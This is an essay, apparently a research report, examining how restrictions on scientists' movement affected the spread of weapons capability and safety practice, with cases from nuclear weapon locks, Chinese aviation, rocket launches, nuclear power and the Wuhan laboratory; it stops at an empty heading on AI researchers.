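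The Soviet programme had trouble passing on knowledge even within the Soviet Union. When officials set up a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, they sent experienced staff from an older military plant, but getting production right still took several years. A discussion of the book published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, lists rigid central planning and short supplies among the reasons. It also lists secrecy and political interference, which encouraged staff to concentrate on following the "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake their results. Someone who left such a programme might have known her own step well but little about the others.

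These obstacles are somewhat reassuring about a single defector, but less so about a team. The Soviet Union overcame them well enough to run the largest biological weapons programme in history, because it could keep whole groups of specialists together and fund years of mistakes. Vogel writes in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that how emigrants might have spread such skills is still poorly understood.

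The payments also brought in safety practice. Foreign partners and auditors visited institutes that had been closed to outsiders for decades, and Western money paid for better security around dangerous microbes and nuclear material. American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated on warhead safety during the same years. Most of the people who carried safety practice were visitors, while the scientists who might have spread weapons know-how stayed at home. It is unclear how many of the new habits lasted after the money stopped.

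### The cases nobody wrote up

All these cases except the last are famous because someone succeeded in carrying a capability abroad. An artisan who smuggled himself to Philadelphia but failed to build a working machine would be forgotten, as would an overseer who took a good inspection routine to Ohio. Famous cases will therefore nearly always show capability spreading better than safety practice, even if ordinary migrants spread both equally well.

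The remedy is to start with a list of everyone who moved, drawn up for some other purpose. Jeremy found such a list in the returns of British "enemy aliens" that American marshals compiled during the War of 1812. A historian could trace a random sample of the textile workers in those returns to see how many built a mill and how many of those mills burned down. The payment records of the International Science and Technology Center might be used in the same way for Soviet scientists.

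Even a fair sample of cases would leave the effect of the restrictions uncertain. Slater and Khan got around the rules, so their cases show how the rules failed but not how many other people the rules stopped. Qian faced two restrictions with opposite effects, because the United States first kept him from leaving for five years and then sent him away. In most of the cases, the technology could also spread by several routes at once. China had Soviet missiles as well as returnees, and American factory owners could read the British acts.

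In the table, "unknown" means that the available histories don't settle the point.

| Case | What was restricted | Who moved | Capability that arrived | Safety practice that arrived | Who carried the safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | Emigration of artisans and export of machines from Britain | Slater, 1789 | Working mill, 1790 | Slow-burning mills, 1820s; factory inspectors, 1879 | Mill owners and insurers; labour groups and officials. Slater's part: unknown |
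| Atomic bomb | Academic posts in Germany, from 1933 | Szilard, Franck, Frisch, Peierls and others | First bomb, 1945 | Franck Report, 1945; Pugwash, 1957. Effect on laboratory safety: unknown | Refugees together with other scientists |
| Istanbul University | Academic posts in Germany, from 1933 | Several dozen academics | University medicine, law and science, from 1933 | German-style institutes and seminars, from 1933. Safety practice: unknown | Refugees with government backing |
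| Chinese missiles | Qian's work and exit, 1950–55; Soviet aid, from 1960 | Qian, 1955; about 100 other returnees; Soviet experts until 1960 | Copied missile, 1960; Chinese design, 1964 | Stricter testing and quality control, 1962–64 | Chinese engineers after a failed launch, with Qian leading the inquiry. Foreign origin: unknown |
| Pakistani centrifuges | Access to secret URENCO designs | Khan, 1975 | First enriched uranium, 1978; weapon tests, 1998 | Formal control of weapons, 2000. Safety at the enrichment plant: unknown | Pakistani military |
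| Soviet weapons | Exit of people with secrets, 1990s | Few known cases; full number unknown | Unknown | Security and biosafety projects inside Russia, from the 1990s. How long the habits lasted: unknown | Foreign partners and auditors |

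## How nuclear weapon safety passed, or failed to pass, between rivals

A government wants to keep its weapon designs from a rival, but it has good reason to want the rival's weapons to be safe, since an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war. The United States has therefore sometimes considered helping to protect weapons that were aimed at it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four such cases: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan, and Russia after the Cold War. These cases look like a cleaner test of how safety practice travels than Slater's mills or Qian's missiles, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although the best locks are hard to separate from the rest of the bomb.

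### Locks, sensors and the weapons around them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The first PALs were developed mainly because of worries about allies. In about 1960, American inspectors at a West German airfield found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry on guard. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without orders, Harold Agnew, a physicist in the inspection group and later director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

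In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces. American commanders had resisted the locks, fearing that one might fail in a crisis. In 1974 the defence secretary found that many smaller weapons still had none.

Early permissive action links (PALs) were combination locks with three or four digits. Some blocked an electrical circuit, and others blocked a space that a component had to enter before the weapon could fire. Someone with time and tools might have got around them, so designers later put the locks deep inside the weapon. Advanced versions disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to tamper with it.

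An environmental sensing device mainly guards against accidents. A missile's warhead normally goes through strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. The device keeps the warhead unarmed until it detects these stages in the right order, so a warhead that falls off a lorry stays unarmed.

An engineer could explain the idea of a combination lock in an afternoon. But designing a lock that nobody can bypass requires knowing which parts the weapon can't work without and how they fit together, and setting the sensor requires knowing how the missile flies. A foreign adviser on an advanced device would therefore have to learn a good deal about the recipient's weapon or reveal as much about her own.

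How well a lock protects a nuclear weapon depends on the people who use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the American air force had set the lock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that until 1977 crews checked that the zeros were in place. The air force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, the air force had accepted the locks but not the safety culture that was supposed to come with them.

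### Why contact should matter

Ding argues that simple safety ideas can spread without close contact, whereas complex ones need trusted, repeated contact. A foreign engineer who learns the idea behind an early permissive action link (PAL) can work out most of the rest at home. An advanced device also requires tacit knowledge, so she is likely to need help.

The laser builders Collins studied could telephone an expert, but weapon designers in rival countries have to consider what their questions might reveal. The country receiving help risks revealing how to disable its weapons, and the country giving it risks revealing how to build better ones. Designers are more likely to take those risks with people they have worked with for years on less sensitive subjects.

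Ding therefore concludes that the networks most likely to leak sensitive technology are also the ones that spread complex safety methods. A government that closes these networks to protect its secrets makes it harder to pass on anything beyond simple safety ideas. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the PAL precedent in suggesting that talks on incident reporting might be safer than technical cooperation.

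### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

Ding uses the Soviet case as an example of an idea that needed little help to spread, since no American engineer had to visit a Soviet weapon plant. American scientists discussed locks for nuclear weapons with Soviet colleagues at meetings, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan.

The Soviet Union eventually locked its weapons. When it collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it without codes controlled from Moscow. The idea may not have come from the Americans, however. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to keep control of their warheads, and an engineer who had to prevent unauthorised use might well have thought of a combination lock without hearing a speech about one. The case is stronger evidence that contact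 was unnecessary than that the speech and meetings made a difference.

### China and the laboratory exchanges

China's weapon scientists first asked for PALs well before the exchanges of the 1990s. In 1982 Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and he brought their request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

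Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, he and his colleagues concluded that Chinese engineers had designed their warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point by accident. They also seemed to lack newer explosives that are harder to set off by accident. Hecker's team thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

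That October, Hecker and four colleagues visited the headquarters of China's weapon laboratories in Mianyang. Their hosts were especially interested in working on safer warheads, and Hecker recommended to Washington that the laboratories do so. He also wanted to include basic science, which he thought was the best place to build trust. But the State Department limited the early cooperation to non-proliferation and safeguards, which are methods of measuring and tracking nuclear material to prevent theft or diversion. Officials from six parts of the American government supervised the programme. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapon programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

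Ding found that China again asked for help with PALs during these exchanges but received only basic protection methods. The main joint project, held in Beijing in June 1998, was a week-long demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material. Hecker later learned that only about 100 of the 20,000 employees at China's weapon laboratories worked on that subject. The approved programme therefore had little to offer most of the people who designed and maintained the warheads.

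The programme ended because of the Cox report. A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox first investigated American help with Chinese rockets, then extended its inquiry to the weapon laboratories. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

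A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that this had probably accelerated parts of its weapon development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and noted that scientific contacts could be valuable for weapon safety. Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. By then American officials and members of Congress were strongly discouraging contact, and the Chinese government had cut its ties with the American weapon laboratories.

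### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan received about $100 million of American help with nuclear security from 2001, in a programme that stayed secret until 2007. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment, radiation detectors and training, but no advanced devices. American officials decided that they could not legally share permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. According to American officials, Pakistan later built its own coded locks.

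Russian and American weapon scientists got much further. They began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, when Russia's weapon institutes were desperately short of money, and a 1994 agreement let them exchange information on warhead safety and security. After years of joint work, they developed a system for monitoring warheads. The two sides met as equals, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. Hecker expected China to learn more than it taught in any collaboration, so American officials had more to fear from working with China than with Russia.

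### Other explanations

The four cases fit Ding's argument, but they also fit other explanations.

| Case | Outcome | Expert contact | Political cost in Washington | Legal obstacle | Recipient's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Heard the basic idea | Slight | Low for a speech | None for a public speech | Favoured central control |
| China, 1990s | Basic protection methods | Growing, then cut off | High | Disputable | Asked for help |
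| Pakistan, from 2001 | Basic equipment and training | Slight | High for advanced devices | Strong | Feared a hidden switch |
| Russia, from 1994 | Joint monitoring system | Close, over many years | Fairly low at first | Agreement in place | Wanted cooperation |

Political risk fits the pattern about as well as contact does. Politicians could defend a speech to the Soviet Union or joint work with a weakened Russia more easily than showing Chinese engineers how to protect a warhead. Hecker's account of the 1990s also suggests that politics helped determine how much contact there was. The scientists had begun to build close ties, but Washington's restrictions then kept them from following up on the research they had discussed. If that is usually the case, contact is only an intermediate step, and experts can't build trust unless their governments let them.

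Ding could reply that even if Washington had approved work on warhead safety in 1994, permission wouldn't have been enough, because American and Chinese designers had met only a few times. Hecker himself planned to start with science and safeguards and move to warheads once trust had grown. Both factors probably mattered, but in China's case the process ended for political reasons before a lack of trust could stop it.

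The law is less convincing as a general explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China first tested a bomb in 1964, so the legal objection to helping it was debatable. Pakistan did not test until 1998, so the case against helping it was much stronger. Washington also found a way to help when it wanted to. In the early 1970s, French scientists described their work on PALs, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. Officials believed this "negative guidance" kept them within the law.

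The recipient's position mattered most in Pakistan's case. A government that fears its adviser might sabotage its weapons will refuse a complex device even if the adviser is willing to share it. A mechanical lock that the recipient builds from a public description carries no such risk, so simple ideas have an advantage beyond the one Ding stresses.

Four cases can't separate these explanations. They all have the same donor, and the Soviet Union is the only one in which a simple idea seems to have been enough. It would help to study a country whose experts had worked closely with foreign designers even though helping it was politically costly, or one where politicians were willing to help but the experts had never met. Many of the people who could describe such exchanges also took part in them. Hecker, for example, is a valuable witness, but he is defending a programme he championed.

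Hecker's evidence on leaks is more convincing because it runs against his interest as a defender of the exchanges. He believes Chinese scientists came to American laboratories mainly to learn how good research institutions worked, and that returnees brought home better experimental discipline and better ways of checking computer models against experiments. China's weapon laboratories used both to build up their capability. His account gives some support to Ding's view that useful technical know-how spreads through the same contacts as safety practice, although Hecker is describing legal learning, not theft.

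### Safer weapons and riskier deployment

Critics of safety aid worry that a government with safer weapons will deploy them more aggressively. The United States provides some evidence for this. Its commanders came to accept permissive action links (PALs) partly because these locks let them spread weapons more widely across Europe without losing control of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country keeps 20 warheads ready to launch, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year. A new device cuts that chance to 1 in 100,000, and the government responds by putting 200 warheads on alert. The expected number of accidents per year is the same in both cases:

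20 × 1/10,000 = 200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002.

Safety aid reduces accidents only if it cuts the risk per weapon by a larger factor than the number of ready weapons grows. Even if the overall accident risk stays the same, neighbours may feel more threatened by 200 ready warheads than by 20. But a country that disperses its weapons widely has less reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack, so it may feel less pressure to fire first.

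Refusing aid didn't keep China's arsenal small. China may now have 600 warheads, up from a few hundred. It also made its warheads safer on its own. During Hecker's 1994 visit, his hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. He later learned from research by Hui Zhang at Harvard that China had tested principles for more advanced warheads that same week, which would later allow it to put several warheads on one missile. China says it demonstrated the safer type of explosive in its final test, in July 1996. The same series of tests therefore improved both safety and capability, and a foreign adviser might have found it hard to help with only one.

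### What later cooperation achieved

The exchanges were more successful in China's civilian nuclear sector. From 1984 the Department of Energy paid for training and visits, and by July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn safeguards. Hecker credits these scientists with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. They also set up programmes to track nuclear material, beginning at two power stations. Their employer, the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy, needed the safety practice they brought home because the institute became responsible for the technical side of China's treaty obligations.

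On his first visit to the institute in 1994, Hecker found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He reports dramatic improvement over roughly 40 visits in the next thirty years. Civilian cooperation continued at a lower level after the Cox report. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. China also worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency over those years, so American visitors were not solely responsible for the improvement.

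The weapon laboratories never resumed the exchange. In late 2003 the head of the American nuclear weapon agency, Linton Brooks, wrote that he was willing to start again. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because they still believed the Cox report. The report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, whose families and friends seemed to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements.

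Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. But he also writes that he isn't sure how much the weapon complex adopted, since the Americans had lost direct contact with it. The second statement is safer to rely on. Economists would like to compare the civilian sector, which kept its foreign contacts, with the weapon laboratories, which lost their American ones, but outsiders can't observe safety practice in the laboratories well enough.

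Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and kept up unofficial contact with Chinese specialists. After 2013 China severely restricted their foreign travel, so the meetings took place mostly in Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops there between 2014 and 2019. At one, participants imagined how terrorists might attack a fictional city with radioactive material. At the next, they compared ways of detecting the material before it arrived. Later workshops dealt with North Korea.

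The organisers focused on threats and planning, and largely avoided equipment design. This eased American worries about giving away technology, and the organisers thought China could already build whatever security system it wanted. Brandt and Hecker acknowledge that the success of such programmes is hard to measure. They cite good attendance and requests to continue, which show that people valued the meetings but not that any site became safer.

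The pandemic interrupted the workshops in early 2020, when official cooperation was already declining. Yanliang Pan, in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), links a 2018 change in American policy partly to fears that China might use civilian reactor technology for naval propulsion. By 2026 strategic competition had disrupted official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In July 2026 NTI helped run a two-day unofficial dialogue at the training centre the two governments had opened in 2016.

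China's weapon laboratories kept advancing after the Americans left. Hecker remembers primitive facilities in 1994 and now considers China competitive in most of the technology for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. The laboratories founded their own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. The school reduced their need for returnees while American suspicion was making returnees harder to recruit.

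Chinese scientists have also worked with Russian weapon institutes since the early 1990s. Russian publications describe a great deal of joint research relevant to weapons but contain little about safety, security or safeguards. Secrecy may hide some safety work, and Hecker's team suspected that Russia had helped with PALs. Still, Ding's theory is only that complex safety methods need close contact to spread. Chinese and Russian scientists have had that contact, but they seem to have used it mostly for weapons research.

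## Safety in aviation, space launch, nuclear power and biology under restriction

It is easier to see whether safety practice arrived, and who or what brought it, in civil industries than in weapons laboratories, because outsiders can count plane crashes and failed rocket launches but not a laboratory's near misses.

### Sanctions and accidents

The broadest statistical evidence concerns restrictions on trade, not on people. McLean and Whang (2020), in *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, studied whether economic sanctions make industry more dangerous, measured by the damage that accidents cause. They reasoned that sanctions slow an economy, so factories run less and have fewer chances to fail. But sanctions also reduce companies' revenue, which may lead managers to spend less on safety.

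Suppose, with invented numbers, that output falls by 10% while accident damage per unit of output rises by 20%. Total damage then rises by 8%:

0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

If damage per unit of output rose by less than about 11%, total damage would fall, and the sanctions would seem to have made the country safer.

McLean and Whang found that accident damage rose under sanctions only in countries that were not democracies. They argue that democratic governments have a stronger reason to enforce safety rules when companies try to cut costs, because voters can remove politicians.

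Authoritarian governments may hide accidents, but that would normally make the increase look smaller than it was. A more serious problem is that governments under heavy sanctions are often also at war or in an economic crisis, and either can cause accidents on its own. Sanctions on democracies may also be milder. Because sanctions restrict money and goods, the study can't show what happens when only the experts stop travelling.

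*Dying for Globalization?*, which covers 137 countries, suggests almost the reverse, that global economic ties make major industrial accidents more likely because they encourage poor governance and safety violations. The 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people, fits that argument. Both ideas can be true if foreign companies differ in what they ask for. A buyer that only wants cheap chemicals may encourage shortcuts, while one whose reputation is at risk may insist on inspections.

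### China's airlines

McLean and Whang's reasoning implies that an authoritarian country with a fast-growing economy should have dangerous airlines. China's airlines were dangerous in the 1990s, but a decade later they were among the safest in the world. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that he found this record puzzling. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed to China as a model when it was trying to help India improve its aviation safety.

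When China bought its first American jets, ten Boeing 707s, in 1972, the contract also committed Boeing to train flight crews in Seattle and run a training facility in Shanghai, according to MacroPolo. China was very short of qualified pilots at the time.

Regulators followed in the 1980s. As the FAA's historian recounts in *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus, 2010), a Chinese delegation took a five-week course in 1982 on how the FAA checks that aircraft are fit to fly. Under a 1986 agreement, FAA staff inspected the production of McDonnell Douglas jets at a factory in Shanghai. China reorganised its aviation authority on the American model, and between 1987 and 1991 the authority stopped managing the airlines' daily operations and concentrated on regulating them.

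This did not make flying safe. By 1994 China had 40 airlines, and growth was straining the system. *China's Air Safety Overhaul* (Fuller) describes a series of fatal crashes between 1990 and 2002. Boeing, Airbus and the FAA gave free training from the mid-1990s and helped rewrite the rules, yet crash rates stayed high for the rest of the decade. A joint American and Chinese review in 1997 concluded that China's oversight met international standards but would need more resources to keep up with traffic growth. Boeing (2000) reports that in 1998 and 1999 it helped the Chinese authority train "check airmen", who use a simulator to test whether other pilots can handle emergencies.

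In Fuller's account, the rules became enforceable in 2002, when China's leaders put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the aviation authority and held him responsible for meeting safety targets. He could shut down airlines and dismiss regulators. He sent Chinese officials to learn from their American and European counterparts, let foreign investigators visit crash sites, and allowed the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to audit Chinese airlines and publish the results. By the late 2000s, Chinese airlines had lower fatal-accident rates than airlines in Europe and the United States.

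The turning point may have come earlier. Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an independent safety body, credits regulators who slowed the industry's growth after several accidents in about 1997, and notes that China had not had an airline accident since 2004. Slowing growth costs airlines money, so it is good evidence of safety practice. Yang still worried about inexperienced crews. He described a Boeing 767 whose nose gear collapsed in Beijing while passengers were boarding, because a crew made up largely of trainees had made a mistake.

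The Chinese authorities had a strong reason to accept foreign advice, because they knew the FAA could stop their airlines from landing in the United States or press American airlines not to form partnerships with unsafe Chinese ones. Boeing and Airbus also had a reason to help, since frequent crashes would eventually have hurt sales. In McLean and Whang's theory, pressure from voters makes a government enforce safety rules. In Chinese aviation, some of that pressure seems to have come from a foreign regulator and foreign suppliers.

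China adapted American safety culture rather than simply copying it. American pilots and technicians can report a mistake with some protection from punishment, whereas their Chinese counterparts feared being punished for reporting one. Ding's early interviews suggest that the Chinese authorities overcame this fear by punishing people more for staying silent. He thinks this made reporting as rigorous as in the United States. That may be true of events that leave a record or have several witnesses, but a pilot who alone notices his own mistake could still keep quiet.

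Better aircraft must explain some of the improvement, because the airlines were replacing old planes with modern Western jets that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground. But Indian airlines flew similar jets, and the FAA still thought India could learn from China. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few good years can be misleading. In August 2010 a regional jet crashed at Yichun in north-eastern China, killing 44 people.

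China has also become less open about crashes. A China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, and American investigators helped analyse the flight recorders. Three years later the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report, and they refused a request for information on national security grounds.

American help with aviation safety also spread technical know-how. In 2007 the FAA posted engineers, an inspector and a test pilot to Beijing and Shanghai, mainly to help the Chinese authority certify the ARJ-21, a Chinese regional jet. They watched tests, commented on plans and trained their counterparts on the job. The regulator learned how to judge a new aircraft, and the manufacturer learned how to get one approved. The US government accepted this partly because it expected sales of American equipment to rise. The companies that founded its aviation partnership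 with China in 2004 included Boeing, General Electric and Honeywell.

### Nuclear power

Individual researchers played a larger part in nuclear power. Pan writes that the United States began helping China build a nuclear safety regulator almost from scratch in 1981. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American national laboratories. They then took senior posts at home, where they introduced American safety practice.

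The nuclear specialists are one of the clearest cases of returnees carrying safety practice across a border. They differ from the imagined researcher who joins a company in Hangzhou because they went abroad specifically to learn safety, and came home to organisations that needed what they had learned and gave them authority.

China imported some nuclear safety as part of a reactor's design. In 2006 the American government endorsed a deal in which Westinghouse sold China its AP1000 reactor and the technology behind it. After an accident, the AP1000 can cool itself for about three days without outside power or operator action, so a buyer gets that protection even if its staff are inexperienced. But staff still have to maintain the reactor and respond to smaller faults, and Nakano (2014) found that China's growing fleet was short of people with much operating experience. The American industry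 had plenty of such people but was building few reactors, which Nakano saw as a reason for the two countries to work together.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) offered another source of experience. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It sends specialists from its members' plants to watch how another member's staff work and point out weaknesses. Members also share incident data and can see how they compare with others. The reviews are confidential, which Ding thinks makes them more effective, because the operator of a poorly run plant will admit more to its peers than to the press. The other operators have a reason to press for improvement, since a serious accident at any plant would damage the whole industry.

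Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell how much WANO achieved. China's power reactors have never had a serious accident, but they are mostly young. *China's development model has alleviated concerns about nuclear safety*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, is an interview in which Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, praised the country's safety system and record. He has inside knowledge, but he also depends on China's cooperation. The government's response to the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 is more persuasive than his praise. It stopped approving new plants, inspected the existing ones and did not resume approvals until late 2012, even though it badly wanted more electricity.

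The United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China in 2018, which ended a plan by the American company TerraPower to build an experimental type of reactor there. By then China had trained its own regulators, and its operators still belonged to WANO, so the restriction removed one source of expertise but left safety inspection in place. The United States may also have lost a chance to learn from reactors built in China. Pan notes that lessons from licensing and building the AP1000 there had helped the American project to build two of the reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

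### The Intelsat 708 crash

On 15 February 1996 China launched its Long March 3B rocket for the first time. It carried Intelsat 708, a communications satellite made by the American company Loral. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower, hit a hillside 22 seconds after take-off and destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. It was the third time in 38 months that a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had failed.

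Twelve days later Chinese engineers blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. Insurers, who had already paid out almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures, refused to cover the next launch until China produced a final report and let independent experts review it. These insurers demanded the review themselves, whereas New England's mill owners had needed their own insurance company before insurers rewarded fire safety.

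The state company that sold the launches asked Wah Lim, a senior engineer at Loral, to chair the review. His committee included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, and from European companies. They questioned Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, toured factories, and concluded that a broken wire in that place did not fully explain the data the rocket had sent back. They suggested two other possible faults, one of them in a part that the Chinese team had already ruled out, and recommended testing all three. The Chinese engineers began testing that part ten days after they received the report and found that bad joints between gold and aluminium wiring had caused the failure.

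In its report of about 200 pages, the committee also recommended cleaner handling of parts, stricter quality control and more demanding tests. It expressed serious concern about the safety of people at and around the launch site. Loral's president later testified that he had let Lim take part because of dangers there.

Loral had no licence for any of this. A Pentagon analyst learned of the review from a trade newspaper, and the State Department ordered the companies to stop before a third round of meetings. American agencies disagreed about the harm. The CIA judged that the report had not revealed any significant missile technology, but the Pentagon called the work a serious violation of export controls that was likely to make Chinese ballistic missiles more reliable.

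In 1998 a team from several agencies was more worried about the method of investigation than about the repaired guidance system, which it thought China was unlikely to use in a future long-range missile. Chinese engineers had watched experienced Western engineers work out why a rocket had failed, and could use the same method when a missile failed. The Cox committee, however, judged that engineers could adapt the guidance system for a missile too.

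The law here is stricter than the general rule that exempts published research from export control. Anyone may give a foreigner an encyclopaedia article, but an experienced engineer who produces the same article during a technical discussion because it helps solve a problem with a rocket may be performing a "defense service", which requires a licence. The controls therefore covered much the same kind of help that Collins's laser builders got by telephone. Loral's export officer had wrongly told the committee that it could freely discuss anything in the public domain.

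Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, also records that China reported 28 successful launches in a row after the failures of the 1990s. If each launch had still had a 10% chance of failing, a run that long would have happened only about 5% of the time:

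0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The rockets had probably become more reliable. It is less clear how much the foreign review contributed, since Chinese engineers did the repairs and had strong reasons to keep looking for the fault.

People living under the rockets' flight path gained less. The authorities evacuate some residents before launches, but spent boosters from the same launch centre still fall near villages, and one destroyed a house in November 2019. Unlike satellite owners, villagers could not threaten to take their business elsewhere if rockets kept failing.

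Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports back to the State Department in 1999, and American satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets. The United States had already stopped its engineers from helping, and this change removed most of the customers whose insurers had demanded the review. Since 2011 Congress has also barred NASA from working directly with Chinese organisations without special approval.

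### The Wuhan laboratory

In the spring of 2004 the virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. That year France agreed to help China build a laboratory in Wuhan, modelled on one in Lyon, with the highest level of containment, known as BSL-4. Scientists at this level wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Some French security officials objected because they feared China might use the Wuhan laboratory for weapons research.

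French companies supplied the laboratory's design and essential equipment, and Chinese companies did much of the construction, which ended in early 2015. France's prime minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, attended an opening ceremony in February 2017, and the laboratory began operating about a year later.

Members of the Wuhan staff trained in Lyon as planned, and the institute also had help from a university in Galveston, Texas, that runs a similar laboratory. France had expected about 50 of its researchers to work in Wuhan over five years, but French journalists later reported that only one French specialist had spent long there. They also reported that the joint committee overseeing the cooperation had stopped meeting in 2016. Either French security worries or a Chinese wish for control could explain why so few French experts went, and the reason remains unclear.

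Some staff at the Wuhan laboratory had practised in a working laboratory abroad, so it was better off than the steel plant at Tangshan, which got its Soviet furnace but no training. But the Wuhan laboratory lacked a group of experienced colleagues on site who could watch the routines and correct mistakes.

In January 2018 American diplomats who had spoken to scientists at the institute warned Washington of a serious shortage of the trained technicians and investigators needed to run the laboratory safely. They also described Chinese policy on its work as unclear. The institute wanted more American help. The diplomats favoured giving it, according to the *Washington Post* columnist who first disclosed their messages, in 2020. They were not safety inspectors, and a new laboratory might well be short of staff, but the shortage was in skills that the French visitors might have taught.

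None of this shows how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The dispute over its origin rests on other evidence, and the institute did much of its coronavirus research in laboratories with lower containment.

The laboratory also had no foreign inspector comparable to those in aviation or nuclear power. China's accreditation body approved it in 2017, but no international organisation routinely inspects BSL-4 laboratories. Governments rarely accept foreign inspection of dangerous biology, although the World Health Organization does inspect the two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, that keep the last known stocks of smallpox virus.

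### What a restriction on people takes away

In aviation and space launch, Chinese organisations improved their safety practice when someone with power over them demanded it. A visa rule doesn't remove that power, because the FAA could have refused landing rights even if no Chinese pilot had ever trained in Seattle. A trade ban can remove it, as happened when American satellite owners stopped using Chinese rockets.

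Inspection depends much more on travel. FAA engineers lived in Shanghai, and WANO's reviewers have to watch control room staff in person. Training often requires travel too. A 2007 course for Chinese aviation managers began with two weeks in China and continued with twelve weeks in the United States, so it would have ended if the United States had barred the managers from entering or China had refused to let them leave.

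Visits can stop even when neither government objects to them. In 2008 the State and Justice Departments began to require any country receiving technical help from the FAA to promise to protect the United States against resulting legal claims. China was reorganising its aviation authority at the time and did not answer American requests for months. In July 2009 the FAA cancelled a management workshop in Beijing. Kraus writes that almost 25 years of cooperation seemed at risk, although the FAA found a form of technical evaluation that needed no such promise. The two sides signed their first agreement with the new wording in May 2010. Kraus reports no effect on safety, and a delay of months is too short to show one.

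Accident data can cross a border without anyone travelling, but somebody has to interpret it. Chinese rocket engineers had all the data from the failed Intelsat launch and still ruled out the actual cause until outsiders questioned them. A company must also trust the people it admits its mistakes to. Restricting people's movement is therefore likely to weaken both inspection and the use of shared data, but leave much of the outside demand for safety intact.

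How much a restriction harms safety depends on whether anyone else can do the inspections. When American nuclear companies had to withdraw in 2018, WANO and the International Atomic Energy Agency could continue their work. The Wuhan laboratory had no such body when the French researchers failed to arrive, and neither did China's weapon laboratories when the American exchanges ended. Operators created WANO only after Chernobyl, when they saw how much an accident at one plant could harm the rest. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that AI had not had an accident on that scale, which he thought made it harder to start preventive work.

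## Where AI researchers have gone, and how training know-how has spread

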